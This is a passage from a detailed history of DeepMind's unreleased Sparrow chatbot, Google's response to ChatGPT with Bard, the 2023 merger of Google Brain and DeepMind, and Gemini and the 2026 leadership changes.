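It also gives a fuller account of his worries than Time does. Hassabis said that language models sometimes "hallucinate", stating falsehoods as fact. He thought this acceptable in an entertainment chatbot, but asked how many mistakes people would tolerate in medical advice. He added that nobody can fully test a system that learns, which makes an error rate of zero very hard to reach. These worries applied to Sparrow, because training had not improved how well it followed the rule against medical advice.

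### How "considering" became "will"

Some press reports were as cautious as Time's. The Independent (2023) reported that DeepMind was "considering" a release and that Sparrow "could" come out as a private beta that year. *Google's DeepMind might release ChatGPT competitor Sparrow this year* (Bourne, 2023) relied on The Independent and also used "could".

Hassabis had told Time that DeepMind was considering a private beta, but within days other outlets made the plan sound more definite. The AI news site The Decoder wrote that Hassabis was raising the prospect that Sparrow "will go into" private beta later in the year. Ben's Bites told its subscribers that DeepMind was running a closed beta in 2023. On 18 January, less than a week after Time's article, Tech Newsday's *Google linked DeepMind set to launch an AI to outclass ChatGPT* (2023) reported that DeepMind "has announced" that Sparrow would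 be available soon, though DeepMind had made no such announcement.

Axios, whose reporter had spoken to Hassabis, wrote that he "first told Time magazine" that Sparrow would be released more widely. "First" might mean that he had since told Axios the same thing, but the article quotes him on many subjects and not on this one. As written, the sentence is a stronger version of Time's paraphrase.

The five articles about a coming beta all derive from one sentence in Time. The Independent, The Decoder and Axios credit Time, and Bourne credits The Independent, so the number of reports adds little to the evidence.

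Accounts of Sparrow's features also changed. Time had reported that DeepMind was still working on getting Sparrow to cite sources. The Independent reported that Sparrow could already do this and ChatGPT could not, and Tech Newsday repeated the claim. Some journalists treated the September 2022 research paper as a release. *DeepMind Unveils New AI Chatbot* (Evans, 2022) said that DeepMind had "launched its new chatbot offering", and Tech Newsday gave September 2022 as Sparrow's release date. Axios' phrase "more widely" may come from the same confusion, since it implies that some people outside DeepMind already had access. The only outsiders known to have used Sparrow were the paid raters who helped train and test it.

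### Was citing sources really unfinished?

The Independent was right that Sparrow could already show its sources, as the version in the 2022 paper did. DeepMind cannot have spent 2023 adding this feature from scratch, although the wording in Time and Axios, taken literally, suggests that it did.

DeepMind could well have been improving Sparrow. The evidence did not always support the answers, and nobody had studied whether Sparrow's sources were reliable. Zuccarelli, the data scientist at CVS Health, told VentureBeat that Google's results often reflect the characteristics and culture of the person searching, and that it is hard to decide which source to trust.

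Irving told VentureBeat about other unfinished work. He wanted Sparrow to handle several languages, cultures and dialects without, for example, giving one answer in Spanish and a different one in English. That would require consulting people who knew each language and comparing answers across languages. He was most excited about improving safety in borderline cases, where a reply looks harmful but isn't, or looks fine but has a subtle fault. He wanted to give raters more information and guidance to help them judge such replies. Each of these tasks could have taken many months.

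In September 2022, Irving, one of the project's leaders, also declined to predict whether Sparrow would be most useful as a general assistant, like Google Assistant or Amazon's Alexa, or as a tool for a particular field. Anyone preparing a beta would have had to decide that and pay to run a system that wrote eight replies for every one it showed.

"Citing its sources" was probably shorthand for citing them reliably enough for strangers to depend on. That is a believable reason to hold back a public launch, but a weaker one to hold back a private beta, which developers run partly to find such faults. Hassabis may have wanted a higher standard even for a small test. He told Axios that developers could put safeguards in place "beforehand rather than just fixing them after the fact", and he described the chatbots of the time as "somewhat toy demonstrations".

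### Whether anyone outside DeepMind got access

There is no known launch of Sparrow, and no known sign-up page, invitation, account from a tester or notice of cancellation. The conclusion that DeepMind never released it therefore rests mostly on this lack of evidence, and how strongly the lack supports it depends on the kind of release.

The absence of reports is close to conclusive evidence that Sparrow had no public launch. Journalists wrote several articles about the possibility of a beta, so they would hardly have missed a chatbot that anyone could use. An openly advertised test would probably have left traces too, since the technology press had covered even the small trial of LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen.

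DeepMind could have tested Sparrow confidentially, either with a few dozen people or a few partner organisations under non-disclosure agreements, or with employees elsewhere in Alphabet. Nothing suggests that either kind of test happened, but nothing rules it out.

At Davos in January 2023, Hassabis told Fulterer that Google and DeepMind had been researching such systems but "haven't released them for testing". Some outsiders had been trying LaMDA since August 2022, so he must have been speaking loosely, perhaps of tests open to everyone, or else the translation has lost a qualification. His statement therefore doesn't rule out earlier private tests of Sparrow, and it covers only the period before the proposed beta.

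The only later source that comes close to describing Sparrow's end is aibookreview's review, in *Book Review*, of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis written with his cooperation. The reviewer's summary is that early responses to ChatGPT "such as Sparrow and Bard were shelved or off-target". Bard did come out, so "shelved" presumably refers to Sparrow. The wording is the reviewer's own, not a quotation from Mallaby or Hassabis. The reviewer does not say when the decision was made, who made it or why. The reviewer also describes Sparrow as a response to ChatGPT, although DeepMind had published it two months earlier.

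Time reported only that DeepMind was considering a beta test, a plan that could have lapsed without anyone formally ending it. Calling the beta "shelved" suggests that somebody made a decision, and "cancelled" would suggest that DeepMind had first committed to it. On 2 March 2023, Axios still described a release as on its way. Seven weeks later, Google announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain. Nobody has published the date of any decision to drop the beta.

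### Later explanations

People who worked at Google or had access to Hassabis have since explained why the company held back its early chatbots. They described those chatbots in general, or systems other than Sparrow, so their accounts are better evidence of the obstacles Sparrow faced than of what happened to it.

One explanation is accuracy. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with the biographer, Google had working prototypes in 2022 but feared that their hallucinations would damage its reputation as a reliable source of information. Hassabis admitted to Mallaby that the public had turned out to be far more tolerant of such mistakes than Google had assumed. The summary relays Mallaby's account of this admission, not Hassabis's own words, but it agrees with what Hassabis was saying in early 2023 and with the account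 of Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist. Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026) reports Dean as saying that an early Google chatbot did not always get things right "from the search perspective" and had some safety problems.

Thibault Sottiaux, who spent six years at DeepMind before becoming an engineering leader at OpenAI, gives a less flattering explanation. According to *谷歌曾比ChatGPT早一年做出AI聊天机器人* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he wrote on X that DeepMind had built something like ChatGPT, named LMChat, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said the company held it back for fear that it would compete with Google Search, and that Google barred DeepMind from releasing products that might disrupt Google's existing business.

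LMChat may have been an ancestor of Sparrow. The dates fit, since a year before ChatGPT would be late 2021, and Sottiaux said that the project later changed its code name. But the report does not give the new name, and other DeepMind teams could also have been building chatbots. Sottiaux also works for a competitor and was describing events from almost five years earlier. Still, a former employee is in a good position to know about such a rule, and it would have covered a chatbot that answers factual questions by searching the web. If the rule existed, either Google had relaxed it by the time Hassabis spoke of a beta, or a small private test did not count as a release.

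Hassabis had already rejected this kind of explanation. When Axios raised the suspicion that Google had waited to protect its search engine, he said it was not a question of fear and that "it's about being responsible". He conceded that "you have to respond to the current dynamics".

The accuracy explanation is better supported, because several people have given it independently and Sparrow's test results show that the problem was real. But the two explanations overlap, since Google's search business depended on people trusting its answers, and a chatbot that made things up could hurt the business as well as users. According to IT之家, Dean has also said that people inside Google thought the early chatbot was no better than Search, which is a judgement about both quality and business.

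Both explanations are most convincing for the period before ChatGPT. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that could also hallucinate and answer questions people might otherwise have typed into Search. Once Google had accepted those risks for Bard, they no longer explained why Sparrow should remain unreleased.

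## ChatGPT, Google's alarm and the choice of Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within six days more than a million people had tried it, according to Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* ChatGPT could write computer code, college essays and piano pieces in the style of Mozart. Google was worried because people could ask it a question and get an answer in plain sentences instead of a list of links. Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on LaMDA rather than Sparrow.

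### The "code red"

In December 2022, Grant and Metz of The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The newspaper had obtained a memo and an audio recording about the response to ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had changed the plans of many groups. Staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments were to develop and release new AI products, aiming for a conference expected in May. One executive described the effort as make or break for Google's future.

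By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and to demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their executive posts at Alphabet in 2019 but returned for emergency meetings about ChatGPT.

It is unclear who first used the words "code red". The January article credits Pichai. He later said he hadn't used the phrase but didn't deny that somebody had, as Fortune (2023) noted that April. The memo and recording are better evidence of alarm than the phrase, because they concern changes to people's work.

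Grant and Metz do not mention DeepMind among the teams that Google reassigned. In *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, a review of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Knowles (2026) writes that Pichai demanded that DeepMind turn to creating its own large language model as a "code red" mission, which eventually produced Gemini. DeepMind had already built Gopher and Chinchilla, so the demand must have concerned its priorities more than its abilities. If Knowles is right, Pichai wanted a new model from DeepMind rather than a finished version of Sparrow.

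### What executives told staff

At a company-wide meeting in December, an employee asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity" for Google, whose LaMDA model had existed for some time. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", Entrepreneur reported. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* adds that executives thought releasing such models too quickly could damage the company's reputation.

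Pichai made much the same case in October 2025, saying that Google might have launched its chatbot a few months later "in a different world", but that it still had many problems and carried a lot of risk, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reported that he also said Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than OpenAI. Executives had told staff this within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so he can't have invented the explanation afterwards. But he was talking about LaMDA, which he identified as the chatbot that a Google engineer had believed to be sentient, and he gave no reason for holding back Sparrow.

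Other companies' experience suggests the worry was reasonable. In March 2023, Axios listed several AI systems that developers had withdrawn or restricted after the systems produced false information, emotional outbursts or threats. They included Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Galactica, Meta's model for helping scientists.

Google's caution didn't last long. On 1 February, Fortune (2023) described an internal memo, first reported by CNBC, in which Google asked one of its AI teams to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". A spokesperson would not confirm that a public chatbot was coming and said Google was still testing its AI internally. Five days later, Pichai announced Bard.

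### Bard's announcement and its mistake

Pichai (2023) called Bard an "experimental conversational AI service" in *An important next step on our AI journey*. He said that "trusted testers" would get it first and the public would get it within weeks. This was roughly what Hassabis had said DeepMind was considering for Sparrow.

Pichai later told employees that he had announced Bard before most people could use it because Google had decided to involve outside testers. He said the news could then leak, and he wanted to present Bard in the company's own words. Elias (2023) reported this in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting*, a CNBC article that later became an exhibit in the US government's court case over Google's search business.

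The announcement included an advertisement demonstrating Bard, in which a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered that the telescope had spotted galaxies nicknamed "green peas" (World Economic Forum, 2023). It also said that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system, which was wrong because astronomers using a telescope in Chile had photographed one in 2004.

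Alphabet lost nearly $100 billion in market value in one day after news of the mistake spread, according to TechYes' *Google rushed bard announcement report*. Elias puts the fall in the share price after Bard's announcement at almost 9%. But Microsoft had demonstrated a version of its Bing search engine using OpenAI's technology the same week, and Elias suggests that shareholders had hoped for a stronger reply from Google. The $100 billion is therefore a poor measure of what the error itself cost.

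Google's employees were unhappy too. One wrote that "pushing Bard to market in a panic validated the market's fear about us". At a meeting on 2 March, somebody read out a comment calling the first demonstration "demoralizing", and another employee described the launch as a "knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai rejected that description and pointed to Google's long record of AI research.

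Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, told the same meeting that "Bard is not search". He presented it as a creative companion, though he admitted that Google could not stop people from using it to look things up. This confused some employees, because Google had talked a lot about search when it announced Bard. After the announcement, Google had urged all employees to spend a few hours testing Bard and rewriting its wrong answers.

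Google began opening Bard to the public on 21 March, at first through a waitlist in the United States and the United Kingdom.

### Which model Bard used

Bard first ran on a small version of LaMDA. In his announcement, Pichai described it as a "much smaller model" that needed "significantly less computing power", which would let Google serve more people and collect more feedback. Google (2023) confirmed on the day Bard opened to the public that it used "a lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA".

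Google had better models than this one. That spring, the company moved Bard to versions of PaLM, another of its language models, and Pichai said, "We clearly have more capable models", according to The Decoder. Google had evidently accepted some loss of quality to release a cheaper model to the public.

No known source describes DeepMind or Sparrow as contributing to Bard. Pichai's announcement never mentions Sparrow and mentions DeepMind once, in a sentence about how it and Google AI were advancing the field. Axios lists Sparrow as DeepMind's chatbot and Bard as Google's. An encyclopedia article reproduced by EncycloReader also treats the two as separate, reporting that in January 2023 Hassabis was hinting at a rival to ChatGPT while Google employees tested a chatbot called "Apprentice Bard".

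The closest thing to a connection between Sparrow and Bard is Hassabis's interview at Davos, where he answered questions about Google's chatbot and spoke of "our product". DeepMind's researchers may have advised the Bard team, or the team may have read the Sparrow paper. But Pichai promised that Bard would meet a high standard for "quality, safety and groundedness", the three things Google had measured in LaMDA, so his wording gives no reason to trace Bard to anything other than LaMDA.

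### Why a product team might have chosen LaMDA

Nobody at Google is known to have explained why the company did not use Sparrow for Bard, or to have said that it considered doing so. The reasons below are inferences from what is known about the two systems.

LaMDA already belonged to Google, so Pichai could reassign the people who worked on it, and outsiders had been trying it in AI Test Kitchen since August. Sparrow belonged to a laboratory in London with its own management and ethics committee, and only paid raters had used it. Pichai could presumably have insisted on having it, but the handover would have taken time, and Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release.

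Sparrow would also have been expensive to run. The computing needed to produce each token grows roughly in line with the number of parameters, and Sparrow had 70 billion. It also wrote eight replies for every one it showed. Google did not say how large Bard's version of LaMDA was, but if it had 10 billion parameters and wrote a single reply of the same length, Sparrow would have needed seven times as much computing per token and written eight times as many tokens, for 56 times the computing in total. This estimate excludes the searches, the reading of web excerpts and the scoring by the reward models.

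Google could have reduced this cost. Reinforcement learning had improved Sparrow's first attempts, so a product team could have dropped the reranking and shown one reply, though Sparrow had done best in DeepMind's tests with both reinforcement learning and reranking. The team could also have trained a smaller model with Sparrow's rules. The research version of LaMDA also wrote several candidate replies, and Google had to use a lighter version for Bard. Cost is therefore a good reason not to release Sparrow as it stood, but a weaker reason to leave out its methods.

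Pichai also wrote that outside developers would get access to LaMDA the following month and that AI features would soon appear in Search. Using one family of models for Bard and these other products would have saved work. Sparrow already got its evidence through Google Search, so connecting it to Google's systems was clearly possible. But it based each reply on at most one excerpt from one page, which made it less suited to the new features. Pichai wanted them to bring together several perspectives on questions with no single right answer, such as whether the piano or the guitar is easier to learn.

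Time was probably the most important factor. Google wanted a chatbot quickly, and its own staff knew LaMDA and had already tested it with outsiders. Adapting Sparrow, another laboratory's research system, would have taken longer even if it had cost little.

### Why Google had waited

Google's executives had said they feared false answers and the damage they could do to the company's reputation. Critics suspected that they were protecting the search business. Advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee, told Grant and Metz that Google had "a business model issue". He ran Vectara, which was developing similar technology, so he had an interest in presenting Google as trapped.

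Publishers were another concern. The Wall Street Journal reported that a program like LaMDA, which can condense many websites into a paragraph, might deprive those sites of visitors and worsen Google's disputes with news organisations. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* discusses this report and lists a lack of sourcing among Google's internal worries. By September 2022, another part of Alphabet had built a chatbot that showed its sources, but Google still launched Bard on LaMDA. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Google simply waited for the technology to improve.

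Hassabis replied to Axios that it was about "being responsible", which matches what executives had told staff in December. His reply doesn't settle whether commercial interests also played a part. He headed an Alphabet laboratory, so he had reason to defend Google, and Google had already announced Bard by then.

Alphabet may also have been slow because it had two laboratories and neither was responsible for turning a chatbot into a product. Hassabis said of DeepMind and Google Brain that "it was getting complicated having two groups", in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), but he was explaining their merger, not the delay in releasing chatbots. LaMDA's history suggests that the division was not the main problem, because Google was reluctant to release LaMDA even when the decision did not involve DeepMind. According to Mogg, Daniel De Freitas,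 one of LaMDA's developers, and his colleague Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 because they were discouraged by its reluctance to take a chance on their work.

The well-documented fear of false answers cannot fully explain why Google held its chatbot back. The small version of LaMDA in Bard still made things up in February 2023, as the telescope answer showed, but by then a competitor had a popular chatbot and Google did not. One explanation is that before ChatGPT, Google's profitable search engine gave it little reason to hurry, so even a moderate risk of embarrassment was enough to justify waiting, but afterwards waiting became risky too.

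### Mallaby's account of DeepMind

In his biography, Mallaby writes that DeepMind was also slow because Hassabis had underestimated language models. Hassabis thought a machine could not understand the world from text alone. It might read that a dropped glass smashes, or how much something weighs, but it would need to act in the world, or in a simulation of it, to know what those words meant. He later decided he had been wrong. Language models learn partly from feedback given by people who have experienced the world directly.

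He had also expected human behaviour to be far too varied for a model to learn from the internet. He told Mallaby he would once have guessed that describing it might take about 10^50 bits. The internet contained about 14 trillion (1.4 × 10^13) words, which turned out to be enough to capture most of that behaviour. He called the resulting models "unreasonably effective".

DeepMind built Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow despite these doubts. The doubts may help explain why it treated Sparrow as research and did not rush to turn it into a product, although Mallaby does not make that connection in this passage.

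At a 2026 event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby said that DeepMind had not really worried about OpenAI until ChatGPT. When he went to see Hassabis as ChatGPT was "really going viral", Hassabis told him, "this is war", adding that his rivals had "parked the tanks on our front lawn". In the version that aibookreview quotes from the book, Hassabis instead says "This is wartime" and names both OpenAI and Microsoft. The mention of Microsoft would fit a conversation after February 2023, when the company was adding OpenAI's technology to Bing, so he may have said it somewhat later than Mallaby's account at the event suggests.

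The remark sounds very different from what Hassabis was telling reporters about caution in early 2023. He may have meant both, since a person can believe that chatbots need more safety work and still hate losing to a company that released one without it. Mallaby spent more than 30 hours with Hassabis but did not interview Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, so his account of the race comes largely from one side.

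Mallaby said that Google overtook OpenAI within two and a half years of merging its laboratories, and Fortune's interviewer told Hassabis that the launch of Gemini 3 had led OpenAI to declare its own "code red". The lead didn't last. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 after delays to models and a series of prominent departures. Mallaby had also told his audience that the best model would probably change every three months.

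### What waiting cost

Because of its caution, Google lost researchers who wanted to release their work, and OpenAI became the company the public associated with chatbots. Google then had to launch in a hurry, with embarrassing results. The largest loss anyone has put a figure on, the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's value, came only after Google had stopped delaying.

Despite the delay, Gemini had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). Google could pay for years of catching up from its search profits and put Gemini into products that billions of people already used. A smaller company that held back its chatbot for as long might not have recovered.

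It is harder to say what was lost by waiting for safety features in particular. Google kept LaMDA private for several reasons, and it didn't use the time to make the model show evidence for its answers as Sparrow did, since Bard got tools for checking its answers against the web only after its launch. ChatGPT's success shows that millions of people would use a chatbot that did not cite sources. They might have preferred one that did, but neither Google nor DeepMind was offering one to the public in late 2022.

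Sparrow might not have spared Google the telescope mistake, either. An excerpt beside the claim would have made checking easier for whoever prepared the demonstration, but somebody would still have had to read it before publishing. In DeepMind's own test, only 82% of Sparrow's answers were true or mostly true. If that rate held and errors were independent, a demonstration with three answers would include at least one bad answer about 45% of the time.

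Sparrow's raters were paid to examine its answers and could not switch to ChatGPT. A beta might have shown whether ordinary users read the excerpts, put up with a chatbot that refused to give medical or legal advice, and came back the next day.

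## How Google Brain and DeepMind were merged

On 20 April 2023, a month after Google began opening Bard to the public, Pichai announced that DeepMind and the Google Brain team would become a single unit, Google DeepMind. Hassabis, who would run it, wrote to DeepMind's staff the same day. Researchers from both laboratories were already building a language model called Gemini together, and the merger formalized that collaboration.

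### The announcement

In his joint announcement with Hassabis, Pichai gave speed as the main reason for the merger. He wrote that AI was advancing faster than ever and that one team backed by Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress". Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, agreed about speed and added that the laboratories needed "to simplify the way we make decisions". He gave no example of a decision that had been too slow or complicated. Both men promised to develop AI responsibly, but neither described a new safety procedure.

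Executives from both groups joined the leadership, as SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) noted.

| Person | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind | Chief executive of Google DeepMind |
| Jeff Dean | Head of Google's AI and research work | Google's chief scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research |
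| Koray Kavukcuoglu | DeepMind's vice president of research | Research leader and head of a new Scientific Board |
| Zoubin Ghahramani | Vice president at Google Brain | Member of the research leadership, reporting to Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins | Vice president of products at Google Research | Vice president of product |
| James Manyika | Google's senior vice president of technology and society | Same post, and head of Google Research |

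Pichai described Dean's new role as "elevated", but two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. Pichai still put him in charge of Google's most important AI projects, beginning with a series of powerful "multimodal" models, which can handle images, sound and other data as well as text. These models were evidently Gemini, although Pichai did not use the name.

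Google Research lost the Brain team but kept its work on algorithms, privacy and security, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. The Scientific Board, with members from across the merged organisations, was to oversee the new unit's research progress and direction. Hassabis planned to finalise its membership within days, together with Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. He stated no role for the board in ethics or in deciding which products to release.

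Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Sparrow, Bard, ChatGPT or any other chatbot. Their silence is weak evidence about Sparrow's future, because Pichai omitted other important work too. He listed the two groups' main achievements of the past decade, from AlphaGo to the Transformer, but left out Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, even though the people behind those two models were central to what came next.

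### Gemini came before the merger

In a 2026 conversation with three colleagues, which The Transcript Desk published as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean explained how the joint project began. He had been helping to steer PaLM and its successor at Google, while Oriol Vinyals led similar efforts at DeepMind. Dean thought it "silly" to divide Google's computing power and best ideas among teams that weren't really collaborating, and he argued in a half-page memo that they should build one model together. He has not published the memo, and he didn't say when he wrote it. Vinyals recalled that work on Gemini started in early 2023.

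Press reports from the time support him. In March 2023, The Decoder's article *Gemini* summarised a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Brain and DeepMind had begun working together in recent weeks, after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT. Each laboratory had wanted to build its own rival to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, but a person familiar with the situation said this would have taken so much computing power that they had "little choice but to work together". Dean was writing code for the project. The article also mentioned Sparrow as a separate DeepMind chatbot.

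*Gemini* is Latin for "twins", and in a December 2023 post quoted in *Google DeepMind Gemini* (Thompson, 2026), Dean wrote that the twins were the old Brain and DeepMind teams. He said that many of the Brain people had worked on PaLM and many of the DeepMind people on Chinchilla. The name was also a reference to NASA's Gemini programme, which came between its first crewed flights and the Moon landings. Sparrow was based on Chinchilla, but Dean was describing the people who had built the language model and did not mention those who had turned it into a chatbot.

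Alphabet had been moving DeepMind closer to Google in other ways. Alba and Love report that in February 2023 it announced it would count DeepMind among its corporate costs from that year. Until then it had reported DeepMind under "Other Bets", its category for businesses with less immediate impact. In his note of 20 April, Hassabis also thanked Pichai, Dean and Manyika for a partnership formed while they coordinated their efforts "over recent months".

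On 10 May, 20 days after the announcement, Pichai said that Gemini was already in training. A new organisation could hardly have chosen a design, assembled the data and reserved the chips for such a large model in that time. The shared project existed before the merger and was probably one of the reasons for it, so Hassabis had the order slightly wrong when he described Gemini in July as an early benefit of the merger.

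### Why Google wanted one laboratory

Patel (2023), in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, asked Hassabis whether Google had merged the laboratories in reaction to ChatGPT. Hassabis accepted the timeline but called the connection "more indirect". He said that several companies had language models of roughly equal ability, and that the public's eagerness to use one surprised them all. To him, this showed that AI was ready for use outside the laboratory. He said Google would need to focus more on products, spend far more on computing and engineering, and choose its projects carefully, which made merging the two groups the obvious conclusion.

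The reasoning still starts with ChatGPT, so the distinction is a fine one. Hassabis was more direct when he spoke to Fortune in February 2026. He acknowledged that 2023 had been a wake-up call and said that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, meaning two attempts to build a model as good as the best in the world (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*).

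According to DeepMind's Chinchilla research, a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on should grow in proportion, so the best size grows only with the square root of the available computing power. Suppose Google had enough chips to train a model of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. If Google Brain and DeepMind split those chips equally, each could train a model of about 71 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Google would then have two models, each weaker than the single model it could have trained, and little use for the second.

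However, a shortage of chips is a reason to have one big project, which Google already had by March, and the two laboratories could have cooperated on Gemini as separate organisations. Dean's other complaint, that good ideas were stuck in different teams, is a better reason to merge the people too. Rivalry may have been another reason. SiliconANGLE noted reports that DeepMind had been at odds with Google's AI researchers in recent years, and two managements with their own ambitions might have kept arguing over who got the chips.

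### What changed in practice

The clearest change was that Google now had one main programme for building large language models. Google released PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023, and Pichai presented Gemini as the next model. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google in 2021 and later returned to help lead Gemini, said in the 2026 conversation that a unified team was much better than "five small, fragmented ones". Kavukcuoglu said that AI research had once been more academic, and how a laboratory organised its teams hadn't mattered much. Building a frontier model, he said, required a "focused operation", with many researchers working on one plan.

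Google's executives have said more in public about sharing chips than about sharing code. According to the March report, Gemini was using tens of thousands of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Hassabis promised staff common "infrastructure and resources", and Vinyals said a model of this size needs dedicated infrastructure and data teams. None of these accounts explains how the laboratories combined their software or which side's tools they kept.

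The two groups also worked differently. *Google*, by 94040, reproduces a WIRED passage in which a former senior engineer recalls that Dean "let people do their thing" at Brain, while Hassabis's group "felt like an army". Hassabis told Patel that the cultures were more alike than the press had reported, and that he expected a unified organisation by the end of the summer. The eight-hour time difference between London and California was harder to fix. Dean still brought it up three years later, although he thought the team had handled it well.

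Hassabis expected the merger to change DeepMind's relationship with Google's products less than outsiders assumed. An applied team at DeepMind had long worked with Google's product groups, and he said hundreds of launches had used DeepMind's technology, most of them unnoticed by the public. Alphabet had never asked DeepMind to build a business of its own. He said DeepMind's researchers could now work more closely with the product teams than when they were outside Google.

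He also wanted to "deduplicate some efforts", though he named no project to stop. Sparrow would have been an obvious candidate, since Google already had a public chatbot in Bard and was putting its best people on Gemini. But this is an inference from the general policy, which no known statement by Hassabis or Pichai connects to Sparrow.

It is unclear how the merger affected DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which had assessed its projects and papers internally. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the committee on 20 April. In July, Hassabis told Patel that his unit still had "latitude to pick the processes and the systems" that best served its mission. This would have allowed him to keep a separate review, but he was not talking about ethics, and he described the mission as producing the most capable and general AI systems in the world. His remark is evidence that Google DeepMind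 kept some control over how it worked, but it does not show whether the committee continued.

### Was it a good idea?

The people who planned the merger say it was necessary to end duplication. They have a strong case on computing, and Google released the first Gemini model less than eight months after announcing the merger. But they are judging their own decision. When Dean told his colleagues in 2026 that he had been "certain" it was right, he already knew that the teams had managed to work together.

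Others saw the merger as the end of DeepMind as an independent laboratory. The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind Pichai is putting all his chips on one card* said at the time that it "marks the end of an era". Hassabis told Patel that DeepMind had agreed with Google in 2014 to pursue general AI and scientific research, while Brain stayed closer to products. After the merger, the same leaders were responsible for both long-term research and the models Google's products depended on. When both needed the same people or chips, the leaders could easily favor a struggling product over research.

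The merger also posed a risk to safety work. Alba and Love cite a Bloomberg report, published the day before the merger, in which Google employees said the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT. A laboratory with its own management might have resisted that pressure better. But DeepMind's independence was already limited, since it had lost its health division to Google and failed to win a separate legal structure. The merger reduced the separation between DeepMind and Google, though nobody had shown that this separation would protect DeepMind in a serious dispute.

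### From Gemini's launch to the "engine room"

Google introduced Gemini on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Nano for phones, Pro, and Ultra, the most capable. According to Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*, Bard began running on a version of Pro that day, in English, in more than 170 countries and territories. Google said that Ultra beat the best existing results on 30 of 32 academic tests, but held it back until 2024 to finish safety testing.

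Hassabis told Platformer that with Ultra, "We're kind of in beta", and that Google was checking the model's safety and seeing how further training could improve it. Some outside testers had reportedly had an early version of Gemini since September. Hassabis had discussed a similar limited trial for Sparrow in January, but this time he was preparing for a release. Google made Ultra public on 8 February 2024.

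By early 2026, the merger looked like a success. Gemini 3 had outperformed its rivals in late 2025, and Alphabet's shares had risen by about 65% by the end of that year, which Lichtenberg attributes to Gemini 3 and a popular image generator. Hassabis described Google DeepMind to Fortune as the company's "engine room" and compared it to a nuclear power plant connected to Search, YouTube and the Chrome browser. He was proud of this, but serving the rest of Google was a long way from what DeepMind had been in 2014.

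Google lost the lead within months. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but had still not released it in early August. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the company had not prioritized coding enough. One said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals moved ahead on coding and on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

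Google had the same merged laboratory when Gemini 3 was ahead and when Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, so the merger alone can't explain either result. But it may have made a wrong choice more harmful, because with one main programme Google had no second team with its own frontier model and different priorities. Two smaller programmes would have provided that backup, but both might have lacked the computing power to compete.

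### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day. According to his and Pichai's messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he became chair of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He wrote that he believed AGI was close and wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, in charge of Gemini, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams serving developers. He reports to Pichai, and Google DeepMind no longer has a chief executive.

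Dean left Google the same day after 27 years. He started Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, with Alphabet among its first investors. Pichai named only one colleague leaving with Dean, the engineer Sanjay Ghemawat. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* found two more on the new company's website: Vinyals, who had led Gemini alongside Dean, and Quoc Le, a co-founder of Google Brain. Shazeer had gone to OpenAI in June. Of the four people who had discussed Gemini's origins together earlier in the year, only Kavukcuoglu was still at Google. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news.

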